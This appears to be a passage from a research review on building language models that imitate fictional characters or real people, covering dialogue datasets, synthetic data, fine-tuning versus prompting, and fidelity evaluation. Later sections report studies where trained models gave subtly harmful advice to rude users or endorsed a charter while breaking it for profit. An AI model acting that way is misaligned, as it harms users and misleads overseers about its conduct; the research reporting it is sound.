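The researchers' solution was to keep the character's replies and rewrite the other speaker's lines. They first trained a small model to extract dialogue from Chinese novels. It found 94.5% of the lines in a test set, compared with 89.8% for GPT-4o. They kept only characters who speak often and exchanges between two people. GPT-4o then used the surrounding text to write an explanation of every line. The researchers hid the other speaker's original words and had the model use the explanation to work out what an ordinary user might have said. For example, in the classic novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*, Jia Baoyu meets Lin Daiyu and asks about jade. In the rewritten version, a user asks, "Do you have jade as well?", and Daiyu's reply is unchanged.

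The resulting dataset has 21,392 conversations for 369 characters. Rewriting the questions brought their wording closer to a collection of real Chinese conversations, cutting the statistical distance from 0.73 to 0.55. People who checked 100 samples judged that 90% of the questions sounded like a user. But Daiyu's tone when she answers Baoyu belongs to their relationship, and once a stranger asks the question instead, the data no longer shows how she treats Baoyu differently from anyone else.

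The corpus worked better as a reference than as training material. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 6.96 to 7.23 out of 9 when a program searched the corpus for the most relevant scene and added it to the prompt. Fine-tuning the model on the same corpus, mixed with ordinary chat, lowered its score to 6.70 and cut its average reply length from 73 to 27, close to the novels' average of 30. Yin and colleagues argue that dialogue in a novel serves the plot, while a chatbot has to keep its user engaged. That explains the lower score, but it also means the test rewards something other than fidelity. If Daiyu says little in the novel, a model that says little may imitate her better. CoSER's models may have gained from training partly because their test placed them back inside scenes from books.

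### Copyright, platform terms and consent

Copyright is the main constraint on using dialogue from scripts, novels and games. The Harry Potter dataset provides line and page numbers, so anyone who wants the text needs a copy of the books. Wang and colleagues don't distribute the full novels and ask users to obtain permission for anything they derive from the data, but the extracted conversations still reproduce the novels' dialogue. Yin and colleagues acknowledge the rights of authors and publishers and restrict their release to non-commercial research and education. Neither group mentions a publisher's licence in these statements, and labelling a dataset "research only" can't grant rights that the researchers don't have.

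The law is more permissive about training than about publishing. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets research organisations copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access. Others may do the same unless the rights holder has opted out. In June 2025, a US federal judge ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training a language model on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Other courts don't have to follow that ruling. Neither the directive nor the ruling clearly allows someone to publish thousands of verbatim conversations or to sell a chatbot that speaks as a protected character.

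Crowd workers can sign over the rights to the lines they write, but someone else may own the character they play. For chat logs, Gosling and Dale published only conversations whose users had explicitly agreed. They removed personal details as far as they could but warned that some might remain. They describe no agreement with Character.AI, whose model wrote the other side of each conversation, and a user's permission doesn't settle whether the site's terms allow its output to become training data. An interview recording usually belongs to a publisher or broadcaster, and a person who agreed to be interviewed hasn't necessarily agreed to be imitated.

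Wang and colleagues say that anyone who applies their method to private individuals must respect privacy and obtain consent. Consent is harder to get from the other people in the dialogue than from the target. Joan could agree to have her lesson recorded, but half of the recording is Kieran, a child admitting that he didn't understand something. Private messages raise the same problem for every correspondent. The EU's data protection regulation exempts purely personal or household activity, which may cover someone who builds an imitation of themselves and keeps it private. A company or university that trains on the archive isn't exempt, and needs a legal basis, such as consent, for using the correspondents' personal data as well as the target's.

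Deleting the friends' messages would protect their privacy, but it would leave the target's replies without the messages that prompted them, as happened with Wellyanto's dating-app archive. A model could instead paraphrase the friends' side, as CharacterCraft does with Baoyu's. But the target's replies might still mention a friend's divorce or diagnosis.

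## Can dialogue be generated from a description?

For most targets, recorded dialogue is scarce, private or under copyright. A profile is much easier to get, and a language model can use one to write as many conversations in the target's role as a developer wants. This synthetic dialogue fills gaps in collections such as ChatHaruhi, and some training sets consist entirely of it.

### One model for each character

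Shao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Character-LLM*, trained nine small models to play nine people, among them Beethoven, Cleopatra, Socrates and Lord Voldemort. GPT-3.5 wrote all the training data:

1. The researchers took the person's Wikipedia article as the profile and split it into pieces, each about one part of the person's life.
2. For each piece, GPT-3.5 listed 20 scenes that could have happened at that time, with a place and a short background. A passage on Beethoven's harsh lessons with his father might yield a scene at the keyboard in Bonn.
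3. GPT-3.5 expanded each scene into a script. The target has thoughts as well as spoken lines, and everybody else only speaks. The prompt asked for at least 1,200 words, but the finished scenes average under 500.
4. GPT-3.5 also wrote protective scenes, in which an invented stranger tries to draw the target into discussing things they couldn't know about, and the target reacts with confusion.

Each character had between 1,400 and 2,200 scenes, of which fewer than 100 were protective. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of LLaMA 7B, a small open model of the time, on each character's scenes so that Caesar's model wouldn't pick up Newton's knowledge. In one example, Beethoven's model answered a request for a sorting program in Python when trained without the protective scenes, but replied that it didn't understand the question when trained with them.

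GPT-3.5 also scored the models in interviews. They did better than two other 7B models that had a paragraph of description in the prompt, and about as well as ChatGPT, though they were weaker at reflecting the characters' values. Since GPT-3.5 had written the scenes, a high score may mean only that a model matched GPT-3.5's portrayal of Beethoven.

One answer from the Beethoven model shows the risk of invented details. Its answer to a question about his parents included a harsh father, which agrees with Wikipedia, and a mother who worked as a seamstress in Vienna during his early years there. But Beethoven's mother died in Bonn in 1787, five years before he settled in Vienna. A reader who didn't know his life would have no reason to trust one detail more than the other.

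### From nine characters to thousands

Training one model per character is impractical for a service whose users invent new characters every day, so later projects train a single model to play any character. *Large Language Models are Superpositions of All Characters* (Lu, Yu et al., 2024) introduced DITTO, a method in which a model writes its own training data. It uses 3,902 characters collected from Wikipedia and Wikidata. The model reads the profiles of two characters and writes questions that only one of them could answer. For example, Alice could answer a question about the Cheshire Cat but not one about the cartoon *Family Guy*.

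The model then answers each question in character using the full profile. Before training, the researchers delete the profile and leave only a very brief introduction. Training the model to produce the same answers without the profile pushes it to use whatever it has already learned about the character.

The researchers tested DITTO on 100 characters outside the training data. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the test questions and judged the replies. The identity score is how often the judge picked the right character from four options. The knowledge score runs from 1 to 10. The last column measures how accurately a model refuses questions outside the character's knowledge.

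| Model | Identity | Knowledge | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 0.52 | 3.87 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 7B with DITTO | 0.82 | 4.97 | 0.76 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.54 | 4.92 | 0.67 |
| Qwen 72B with DITTO | 0.90 | 6.64 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4 | 0.80 | 7.62 | 0.85 |

The trained 72B model beat GPT-4 on identity but not on knowledge. The researchers started from special versions of Qwen whose earlier training had left out role-play, so an ordinary chat model would probably have gained less.

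Wikipedia covers only people and characters who are already well known. *OpenCharacter* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoided that limit by inventing characters. GPT-4o expanded about 20,000 one-line personas, such as "a writer who documents the impact and influence of the pioneer's work", into profiles with a name, age, birthplace, appearance, experience and personality. The researchers took questions from existing chat-assistant training datasets and assigned three random characters to each, producing about 306,000 question-and-answer pairs. Unlike DITTO, OpenCharacter keeps the profile in the prompt during training, which trains the model to use a profile it is given.

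The researchers compared two ways of writing answers in a character's voice. In rewriting, a model rewords an existing answer. In generating, it sees only the question and the character's profile. When the question was whether brain cells can travel long distances, the rewritten answer kept the original's details about particular cell types and studies, while the generated one lacked most of them and said that neurons don't migrate far.

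Training on generated answers nevertheless produced a better model than training on rewritten ones. On a test with 200 personas, judged by GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B scored 4.62 out of 5 before this training, 4.66 after training on generated answers, and 4.37 after training on rewritten ones. A single model wrote both sets of answers, to the same questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that rewriting did worse because the original answers, which came from early collections, were poor. They still recommend rewriting for games and novels, where answers have to respect the facts of an invented world.

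Even the generated data helped little. The final model scored 4.52 on the full version of the test, up from 4.45. It improved on speech habits (4.05 to 4.27) and on avoiding toxic replies (4.58 to 4.78), though the latter has little to do with fidelity. Consistency with the persona fell from 4.54 to 4.51.

### Can synthetic dialogue add anything?

Suppose a model writes 500 conversations for Joan Pettifer from her five-line profile. In one of them, she tells Callum that she has never liked Leeds, which nothing in the profile supports. A second model trained on these conversations could repeat this invention as readily as the fact that she grew up in Grimsby.

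Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give the general form of the problem. They rely on the data processing inequality, a theorem that no amount of processing can add information about the source of some data. Let X be the truth about Joan, D her profile, and Z the model trained on dialogue written from that profile. The quantity I(X; Z), called mutual information, measures how much Z reveals about X. If the profile is the only link between Joan and the trained model, then

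I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D)

The trained model can't reveal more about Joan than her profile does, however many conversations come in between. The limit changes if some outside signal S also shapes the data:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D) + I(X; S | D)

The last term is the information S adds about Joan beyond the profile. S can come from the writing model's prior knowledge, which is considerable for Beethoven but for Joan covers only what chemistry teachers of her age are usually like. S could instead come from a person. If Callum read the 500 conversations and threw out those that didn't sound like his mother, the rest would contain information about her that was in neither the profile nor the model.

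Without such a signal, generating more text doesn't help in this respect. For example, *Fixed-Persona SLMs with Modular Memory* (2025) builds one small model per game character, much as Character-LLM did. It fine-tuned an intermediate model on about 115 exchanges reviewed by hand, then used that model to write about 564 more. By the inequality, the larger set can't contain more information about the character than the reviewed exchanges and the original model's knowledge did.

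The theorem limits what the data can contain, but it doesn't determine how much a model learns from it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) describes an apparent paradox, that synthetic data makes models more capable despite this limit, and concludes that whatever such data contributes isn't information in the theorem's sense. Synthetic data probably helps because a fact can be present in a form that a model can't easily use. "Strict about deadlines" doesn't show a small model how to answer Kieran, but several hundred worked examples might, even if a better model could have derived them all from those three words.

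DITTO offers a test of this idea. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen models of four sizes on dialogue written by a model of each size. Every trained model did better on identity than the model that had written its data, even when the writer was much smaller. On knowledge, they all did worse than their writers, and the 1.8B model barely improved when its training dialogue came from the 72B model instead of the 1.8B one. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's own knowledge limits what it can say in a role, but that it can easily learn how to play the role.

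The test made the result on knowledge almost inevitable, because none of the test characters appeared in the training dialogue and the writers had answered with the profile open. The experiment shows that skill at playing a role carries over to new characters, but it can't show whether a model learns facts about the characters it was trained on.

The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* has better evidence that synthetic dialogue can teach a model facts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet played 25 characters from the world of one novel, and a smaller model, instructed to ask about that world, played the users. After Qwen3-8B was trained on these conversations, its score on questions about the setting rose from 1.9 to 38.1 out of 100. The facts still had to come from Claude or the written setting.

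Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSPD*, generate dialogue without a separate writer model. They run two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, one with a character profile of about 2,000 tokens and the other with a 100-token summary. The copy with the summary writes a reply. The copy with the full profile then calculates how likely it would have been to choose each word, and training moves the summary copy's probabilities towards those. Given only the summary, the trained model kept 86% of the performance it had with the full profile, compared with 71% after ordinary fine-tuning. It also scored 3.51 out of 5, against 3.27 for a version that learned from a separate 72B model. But the full profiles include sample dialogue, so the method doesn't rely on description alone.

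These gains may reflect better acting rather than changed beliefs. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on a character can produce fluent behaviour while hardly changing what the model internally treats as true.

When the description defines the target, it can't leave out any facts about the target. *Open Character Training* (2025) gives AI assistants a chosen personality by writing down its traits and having the model generate 12,000 transcripts from them. Training on the transcripts strengthened those traits. Nobody can object that the real character would have answered differently, because no other record of the character exists. Joan exists apart from her profile, so dialogue generated from it could differ from what she would say.

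### Dialogue from personality tests

Character-LLM's scenes mostly teach events and manner. In *Capturing Minds, Not Just Words*, Ran, Wang and colleagues (2024) used 14 psychological questionnaires to build RolePersonality, a dataset meant to show how characters think. GPT-3.5 played 46 characters, using descriptions and stored dialogue, and answered open questions such as "Do you regularly make new friends?" A model removed questions that didn't fit a character's background, and the researchers then discarded answers that conflicted with personality labels assigned by people. Callum could provide a similar outside check.

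They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on about 20,000 samples and tested it in two ways. One test compared its personality with the human labels for eight characters left out of the training data, and the other used CroSS's multiple-choice questions about motives.

| Training data | Personality match (%) | Motive questions correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.01 | 34.62 |
| RoleLLM's GPT-written answers | 67.58 | 33.28 |
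| Character-LLM's scenes | 64.45 | 33.54 |
| RolePersonality | 72.10 | 44.54 |
| GPT-3.5, for comparison | 70.27 | 64.52 |

The two older datasets made the model worse at both tasks, so more synthetic dialogue isn't always better. RolePersonality raised the personality score by only two points, on eight characters, and the test used the same kind of questionnaire as the training. The ten-point gain on motives is more convincing because those questions differ from the training data in format and source. The model may have improved there because it got better at working out a motive from a description.

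### When the scene doesn't match the profile

A profile sums up a whole life or novel, but a training conversation covers only a few minutes of it. Joan's five-line profile describes her as suspicious of praise, but nothing in her exchange with Kieran shows this. A model trained on thousands of profiles and conversations paired this way may learn to ignore parts of a profile.

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *BEYOND DIALOGUE*, measured how often recorded dialogue fails to match a character's profile. In a sample of 800 scenes from the Harry Potter dataset, 83.2% failed to match in at least one respect. Hermione's profile might list four ways of speaking, for instance, when a scene shows two. In their own collection of 3,552 scenes from novels and scripts, only 4.2% fully matched the profile on character traits, speaking style and personality type. Personality type mismatched most often,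 in about 81% of scenes. GPT-4o made these judgements, and a short scene gives it little evidence about somebody's personality type, so some of the mismatches may be cases where it couldn't tell.

To fix this, the researchers deleted the traits that a scene doesn't show and added the emotions and relationship that it does. They also created extra training tasks in which the model explains which sentences reveal which traits. In the table below, the "profile followed" columns show the share of conversations that GPT-4o judged to pass all five of the researchers' measures. The "preferred" columns show how often people chose the model's conversation over GPT-4o's.

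| Training data | Qwen2-7B: profile followed | Qwen2-7B: preferred | Mistral-Nemo: profile followed | Mistral-Nemo: preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3% | 38.3% | 39.0% | 34.3% |
| Scenes with original profiles | 38.0% | 64.0% | 34.7% | 62.3% |
| Scenes with adjusted profiles | 44.7% | 67.3% | 43.7% | 65.0% |
| Adjusted profiles and extra tasks | 56.3% | 71.0% | 47.3% | 69.3% |

Training on scenes with their original profiles didn't make either model follow profiles better, but adjusting the profiles helped both. The extra tasks raised the share further, by nearly 12 points for Qwen2-7B but by less than 4 for Mistral-Nemo. The judge used the same tasks for scoring, so part of that gain may come from training on them. In human preferences, by contrast, most of the improvement came from the recorded dialogue itself, even with mismatched profiles, because annotators found the trained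 models' conversation more natural.

Synthetic dialogue should have less of this problem, since the model that writes it is given the profile. The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* nevertheless reports that character consistency improved when it filtered out profile entries that no reply reflects. The 8B model scored 90.9 with the filter and 89.2 without it, but scores varied by about two points between runs. The 4B model's scores differed by 0.3. These results don't establish that filtering helps synthetic data.

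In the same report, the team repeated the whole process on Qwen3.5-9B, a 2026 model, and got no stable improvement. The new model already stayed in character well, and they concluded that dialogue written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet had become outdated as training material. If synthetic dialogue helps mainly by giving models general practice at playing roles, it becomes less useful as new models already have that skill.

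## How does a model take up each kind of data?

A model's answer depends on its weights and its input text. Prompting and retrieval change the input, and fine-tuning changes the weights. Descriptions and dialogue can be used with either approach, though each approach suits the two kinds of data differently.

### A profile in the prompt

Developers place the profile ahead of the conversation, usually with an instruction to play the person. The model calculates the probability of each new word from all the words before it, so "suspicious of praise" in Joan Pettifer's profile makes a cool reply to a compliment more likely. The profile doesn't change the model's weights. If Callum moves to York, a developer only has to edit one line, and if someone deletes the profile, the model stops imitating Joan.

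How much a longer profile helps depends on what the imitation has to get right. Xu and colleagues had plain Qwen2.5-7B play 50 literary characters, once from the full profile and once from a short summary that keeps only the name and core personality. They did this before training anything with OSPD, their method of teaching a model from a fuller profile. GPT-5.1 scored the conversations out of 100.

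| | Full profile | Summary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 85.3 | 80.1 | 5.2 |
| Personality | 78.6 | 65.8 | 12.8 |
| Style | 76.2 | 57.9 | 18.3 |
| History | 68.5 | 42.8 | 25.7 |
| Knowledge | 72.4 | 43.9 | 28.5 |

Scores on history and knowledge fell furthest, since nobody can work out a character's past from their temperament. The test somewhat exaggerates the gap, because 30% of the other speaker's questions came from the full profile. Some of the 18 points on style probably come from the sample dialogue in that profile.

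A model can also leave a detailed profile largely unused. In an example from *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization*, Qwen2.5-7B had the full profile of a character, Dr Selene Orrick. Its reply was fluent and fitted the scene but contained little specific to her. The paper attributes this to ordinary instruction training, which doesn't explicitly reward a model for drawing on a profile. Its method gives extra weight to the words that depend most on the role, and a model trained this way used more of the profile's details. This improves fidelity only partly, because real people seldom recite their own attributes.

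### Sample exchanges in the prompt

Dialogue in the prompt works by example, because language models continue patterns. If the prompt shows Joan answering three excuses with questions, the model will probably have her answer a fourth the same way. A single exchange doesn't establish which feature is the pattern. From the conversation with Kieran alone, the model might pick up that Joan answers excuses with questions, or that she likes jokes about hands.

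Many prompts combine both kinds of data. One method in *Learning to Simulate Individuals from Macro Social Signals* (2026) starts with a third-person description and has a model rewrite it in the first person, as if the person were answering an interviewer. The rewrite must keep every fact and invent nothing. The prompt then adds comments the person wrote, each with the beginning of the article it responded to. The prompt introduces the rewritten description as the person's "own words", although the person wrote only the comments.

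### Retrieval from a store

Retrieval keeps a long message archive outside the prompt, so the model doesn't have to process all of it for every answer. A program cuts the archive into passages and converts each into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages with similar meanings. It converts the incoming question the same way, finds the passages whose lists are closest to the question's, and adds them to the prompt.

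Retrieving passages by search works well for facts. A question about Joan's son will probably retrieve a message that mentions Leeds. Manner is harder, because the search matches topics more readily than situations. If a pupil says that the dog ate his homework, the most useful passage is the one about Kieran's printer, but a search might return a message about somebody's dog. Cutting a text into passages also separates related information. Chen and colleagues noted in 2024 that models with longer context could read whole novels without fragmenting the information about a character.

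### Fine-tuning on dialogue

To fine-tune a model on Joan's dialogue, a developer turns each of her replies into a training example. The context contains everything up to the reply, including Kieran's request, her first answer and his remark about the printer, with or without a profile. The reply is "Has your hand broken?" Training then adjusts the weights to reduce a quantity called the loss:

L = −Σ log p(reply token | context, earlier reply tokens)

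The sum runs over the tokens of Joan's reply. For each one, p is the probability that the model gave to the token she actually used. With invented probabilities, and treating each word as one token, the calculation looks like this:

| Token | Probability before training | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Has | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| your | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| hand | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| broken | 0.20 | 1.61 |
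| ? | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| **Total** | | **9.32** |

Half the loss comes from "hand", the word that makes the reply Joan's. If training raised its probability to 0.10, the total loss would fall to 7.01. Kieran's words affect these probabilities but add nothing to the loss, so training doesn't push the model towards making excuses about printers.

Real replies are just as uneven. Xu and colleagues compared the probabilities that Qwen2.5-7B produced with the full profile and with the summary, and found that they differed strongly for 23% of tokens. Nearly all of these tokens were terms specific to the character, references to what the character knows, or marks of style.

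The effects of fine-tuning last longer than those of a prompt. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), researchers trained models to react as an ordinary person with a certain belief would when talking to a counsellor. When they removed the counselling set-up or replaced it with a standard assistant prompt, the shift towards the belief kept 44% to 88% of its size. While a prompt was present, a one-sentence statement, a persona description, or a description with 8 to 32 training examples also moved the choices of all ten models, by 6.7 to 21.4 points for the most effective prompt. Prompts also reproduced the effects of fine-tuning on other tasks in 14 of 16 cases. In the other two, both involving the small model Qwen3-8B, only fine-tuning worked.

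### LoRA

The weights of a large model sit in many matrices, or tables of numbers. One with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers, and ordinary fine-tuning can change all of them. LoRA keeps the original matrix W fixed and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

W + BA

At rank 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, while A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product has the same shape as W, but training adjusts only 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 numbers, or one for every 256 in W. In practice, developers also multiply BA by a constant that controls how strongly it changes W.

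The rank limits how complicated the change can be. Xu and colleagues used rank 64, which would mean 524,288 trained numbers for a matrix of this size. Because W doesn't change, a developer can keep one copy of the main model and a small add-on for each person imitated, which makes it affordable to imitate every customer separately.

### Why developers usually prompt descriptions and train on dialogue

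Fine-tuning makes a model more likely to produce text like its training text, so training on Joan's messages makes replies like hers more likely. Training on her profile makes sentences such as "Joan Pettifer, 57, has taught chemistry" more likely, but the user wants sentences by Joan, not about her. Putting the profile in the prompt avoids this problem, because the model reads it without being trained to reproduce it.

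Practical differences support the same conclusion. A profile is short and its facts must be exact, so it belongs where the model can access it and the developer can correct it. An archive may be too long for a prompt, and it contains many repeated habits, which models learn well through training. Chen and colleagues call both methods highly effective. In their comparison, prompting is convenient for new personas but uses more tokens, while fine-tuning requires data processing and training for each new persona and can lose information. Later sections give measured comparisons for public figures and private people.

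### Can a model act on facts it has only read about?

Training on descriptions would still be useful if models could turn third-person facts into behaviour. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland et al., 2023) tested this with seven invented chatbots. For example, one training sentence stated that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German, and the researchers then asked the model to reply as Pangolin in a prompt that didn't mention German. GPT-3 trained on 300 copies of each description followed the descriptions at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% without this training, a difference the researchers attributed to noise. Using 300 paraphrases instead raised accuracy to 17%. Even the smallest models learned to repeat the descriptions, but acting on them was harder and improved with model size.

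Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, reused the Pangolin chatbot with a newer model, GPT-4o, and added Axolotl, a chatbot that prefers words beginning with a vowel. They trained the model on descriptions of the chatbots, then on replies with a rising share of such words. After four rounds, half the words in its replies began with a vowel; a model not trained on the descriptions needed seven. GPT-4o mini showed no significant benefit. Training on a description may therefore make later training on dialogue more efficient, at least in a large enough model.

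Training on behavior can also change how a model describes itself. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained only to make risky choices could sometimes describe themselves as risky.

The largest recent experiments concern AI assistants. In midtraining, developers train a model on documents about how it should behave before fine-tuning it on examples. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) found that two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which documents they were trained on first.

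In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow rules that appear in midtraining documents but not in fine-tuning examples. Their models chose ships for trading runs under a charter of seven rules. The documents covered all seven, but the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five. On the other two, GLM-4.5-Air complied 53% of the time with midtraining and 19% without it, while Gemma 3 27B complied 37% of the time with it and 26% without it. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced documents that showed models following those two rules with plain descriptions.

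Fine-tuning examples also overrode documents. When the examples fitted both the charter and the pursuit of profit, the midtrained GLM model followed the charter 90% of the time. After the researchers changed 164 of the 8,192 examples to favour profit, it followed the charter only 13% of the time, although it still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. If imitating a person works the same way, a model trained on documents about Joan's patience and then on a few of her impatient messages might describe itself as patient while snapping at Kieran.

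Models sometimes learn more from descriptions than from examples. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that a model trained on 3,000 documents scored 77% on a test of compassion, compared with 40% after instruction-tuning. The advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated samples. *Social Priors* (2026) cites work by Mayne and colleagues in which models adopted claims that the documents marked as false, so a biography that corrects a rumour about its subject could teach a model that the rumour is true.

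Stories seem to work better than bare statements. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short third-person stories, 100 of which showed a helpful character giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The trained assistant did the same in 16% of its conversations with rude users and never with polite ones. Narration alone also passed on a preference. In other stories, characters gave good advice about spreadsheets while their body language suggested that they liked or disliked the work. Kimi-K2.6 then chose spreadsheet tasks over emotional support 66% of the time after stories in which characters seemed to like the work, 16% after those in which they seemed to dislike it, and 43% after neutral stories.

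These traits pose a problem for imitation because the assistant picked them up without being asked to play the characters. It adopted a helpful character's quirk about 50% of the time and a dismissive character's about 10%. A system prompt that made the assistant dismissive reversed this pattern. A developer who trains a model on stories about Joan may therefore also change how the model normally behaves, and would need a prompt to make it imitate Joan in particular.

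All of these studies used invented chatbots, rules or story characters, and most tested a single habit. They show that a model can learn behaviour from third-person text, but not that it could learn a real person's manner from a biography.

### Training with a long profile and a short one

OSPD uses a description differently. It never trains the model to write the profile out, only to match the word probabilities of a copy that can read the full profile. At each token, k, the training minimises

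(1 − αₖ) KL(S‖T) + αₖ KL(T‖S)

Here S and T are the probabilities from the summary copy and the full-profile copy, and KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. When the full-profile copy gives most of the probability to a few words, as with a catchphrase, α is near 0 and the first term dominates. This term penalises words with low probability under T. For a greeting, where many words would do, α is near 1, and the second term keeps the range of possible replies wide.

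In the first stage of training, the summary copy is given a 500-token version of the whole profile. Later it gets only the character's identity and personality, without their knowledge, style and history. Xu and colleagues say this forces the model to store the missing information in its weights. The trained model stayed in character longer than one trained with ordinary fine-tuning. Between 10 and 60 turns, its consistency score fell from 88.2 to 83.0, while the score with ordinary fine-tuning fell from 82.0 to 60.0.

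Their test on new characters suggests another explanation. On characters from familiar genres that neither model had trained on, OSPD scored 3.44 out of 5 and ordinary fine-tuning 2.93. The gap was also 0.51 in the main test, where the scores were 3.51 and 3.00. The weights can't have stored profiles that were never in the training data, so most of the benefit is probably a general skill at filling out a short sketch. For someone like Joan, that skill would produce a plausible teacher, but it couldn't recover facts missing from the summary. Xu and colleagues also ran the main training comparisons only once, so small differences between methods mean little.

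### When the conversation differs from the training data

A model trained on one set of conversations will meet others. Li, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Generalization in Role-Playing Models via Information Theory*, measure the resulting loss of quality. Let X be the input (the user, the character and the dialogue so far), Y the reference reply and Y′ the model's reply. Their measure is based on mutual information:

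Quality = I(X; Y′) − I(X; Y)

This measure compares how strongly the model's replies depend on the input with how strongly the reference replies do. The drop is the quality on familiar data minus the quality on new data. For the estimate, the researchers also had a model write out how the user, character and dialogue affect the reply. With this step, the scores agreed well with those of LLM judges, but they agreed only weakly without it.

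They also derive an upper limit on the drop:

√(2/3) · H · (√D_user + √D_character + √D_dialogue) + 8Δ^(1/4)

Each D is the distance between the training data and the new data for one part of the input. H reflects how uncertain the replies are, and Δ reflects how far the model's replies are from the reference replies overall. A change in one part of the input alone can therefore make the replies worse.

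The training data had users described in English, real people as characters, and four-turn dialogues. The researchers tested the models with users from five other language backgrounds, with fictional characters, and with eight-turn or reworded dialogues. New users posed the greatest risk, especially Chinese users. Further training with reinforcement learning, which rewards good replies, was the only method that reduced the risk in most cases. Adding about 3,000 generated dialogues gave inconsistent results, and training on a stronger model's written reasoning did worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

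The researchers admit that their limit is loose, and they don't compare descriptions with dialogue. When the target is one person, the character stays the same but the user can still change. A model fine-tuned on Joan's lessons has learned how she answers pupils. Her son Callum would be a new kind of user, and the model might have only the line in her profile that mentions a son to go on.

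## How is faithfulness measured?

Most reported fidelity scores come from one of five measures: word overlap with a real reply, multiple-choice questions, personality tests, scores from an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's answers), and tests in which people try to pick out the real person. None covers all four layers of fidelity equally well.

| Measure | Layer it reaches best | What it can miss |
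|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Linguistic style | A faithful reply in different words |
| Multiple choice | Knowledge and thinking | How the target would say it |
| Personality tests | Personality | Choices in a concrete situation |
| LLM judge | Any layer, in principle | Whatever the judge doesn't know about the target |
| People picking out the real person | Style, and more if they know the target | Anything the conversation doesn't touch on |

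### Overlap with a real reply

ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the model's reply and in a reference reply, allowing gaps. If that series has *k* words and the two replies have *m* and *n* words, the score is 2*k* / (*m* + *n*).

Joan Pettifer's real answer to the printer excuse was "Has your hand broken?" If a model writes "Has your pen broken?", three words match in order, so the reply scores 6/8 = 0.75 but loses the joke. If another model writes "Then write it out by hand.", the reply makes Joan's point, but only "hand" matches, so it scores 2/10 = 0.2. Over many replies, overlap can show that a model uses the target's vocabulary, but it is a poor measure of any one reply. Chen and colleagues add that the reference replies typically come from an advanced language model. In that case, a high score shows only that two models play the part in similar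 words.

Style embeddings, a less literal measure, convert a text into numbers that reflect how it is written more than what it is about. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (Abbas, 2025) tested them on 600 passages of human writing, each with two continuations, one by the original author and one by GPT-4o. A program that chose the continuation closer in style to the opening picked the human one 82% of the time overall and every time for podcast transcripts. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, did better on fiction (96%) but was right on only 33% of the transcripts, so it usually mistook its own continuation for the human one. That is a poor sign for using it to judge dialogue. But telling a person from a model is a different task from telling two people apart, and podcast transcripts may have quirks that make the human text easy to spot.

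### Questions with fixed answers

Multiple-choice tests give an objective score, and researchers often use them to test whether a model can identify a character's motives or next decision. Chen and colleagues recommend them for this purpose because a free reply can be reasonable without resembling the original. But the format makes the task easier, since the model only has to recognise the right answer. A model might correctly choose "Joan reports her colleague" and still be unable to imitate how she would tell him.

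To test personality, researchers give the model a questionnaire or an interview and compare its trait scores with the target's. Such scores can reveal little about the model's decisions. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models play the characters of 40 stories and interviewed each character at intervals about its knowledge, relationships and traits. Average scores were between 87 and 96 out of 100, but a character's score did not predict how much its profile affected its choices in the story.

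### How far do LLM judges agree with people?

LLM judges are popular because they can score any layer, but their scores are only useful if they agree with those of competent people.

*PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a judge can recognise who is speaking, a skill it needs before it can score anything. Each question gives a line by a known character and a reply by an unnamed one. The judge must choose who replied, usually from four candidates with similar profiles. Most models were right 40% to 60% of the time, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 68.8%. Twenty volunteers averaged 90.8%. In one exchange, Harry Potter wonders why Ron doesn't understand him, and the other speaker answers Harry by name. A later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro chose Hermione because the reply sounded careful and logical.

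The gap between people and models is probably smaller in ordinary dialogue, because the researchers selected questions that models tend to get wrong. They kept only questions on which another model, Qwen-max, gave the right answer a probability of 50% or less, and they took the volunteers' questions from cases that DeepSeek-R1 had confidently got wrong. Still, the volunteers found most of these questions easy, so the models were missing clues that a careful reader would use.

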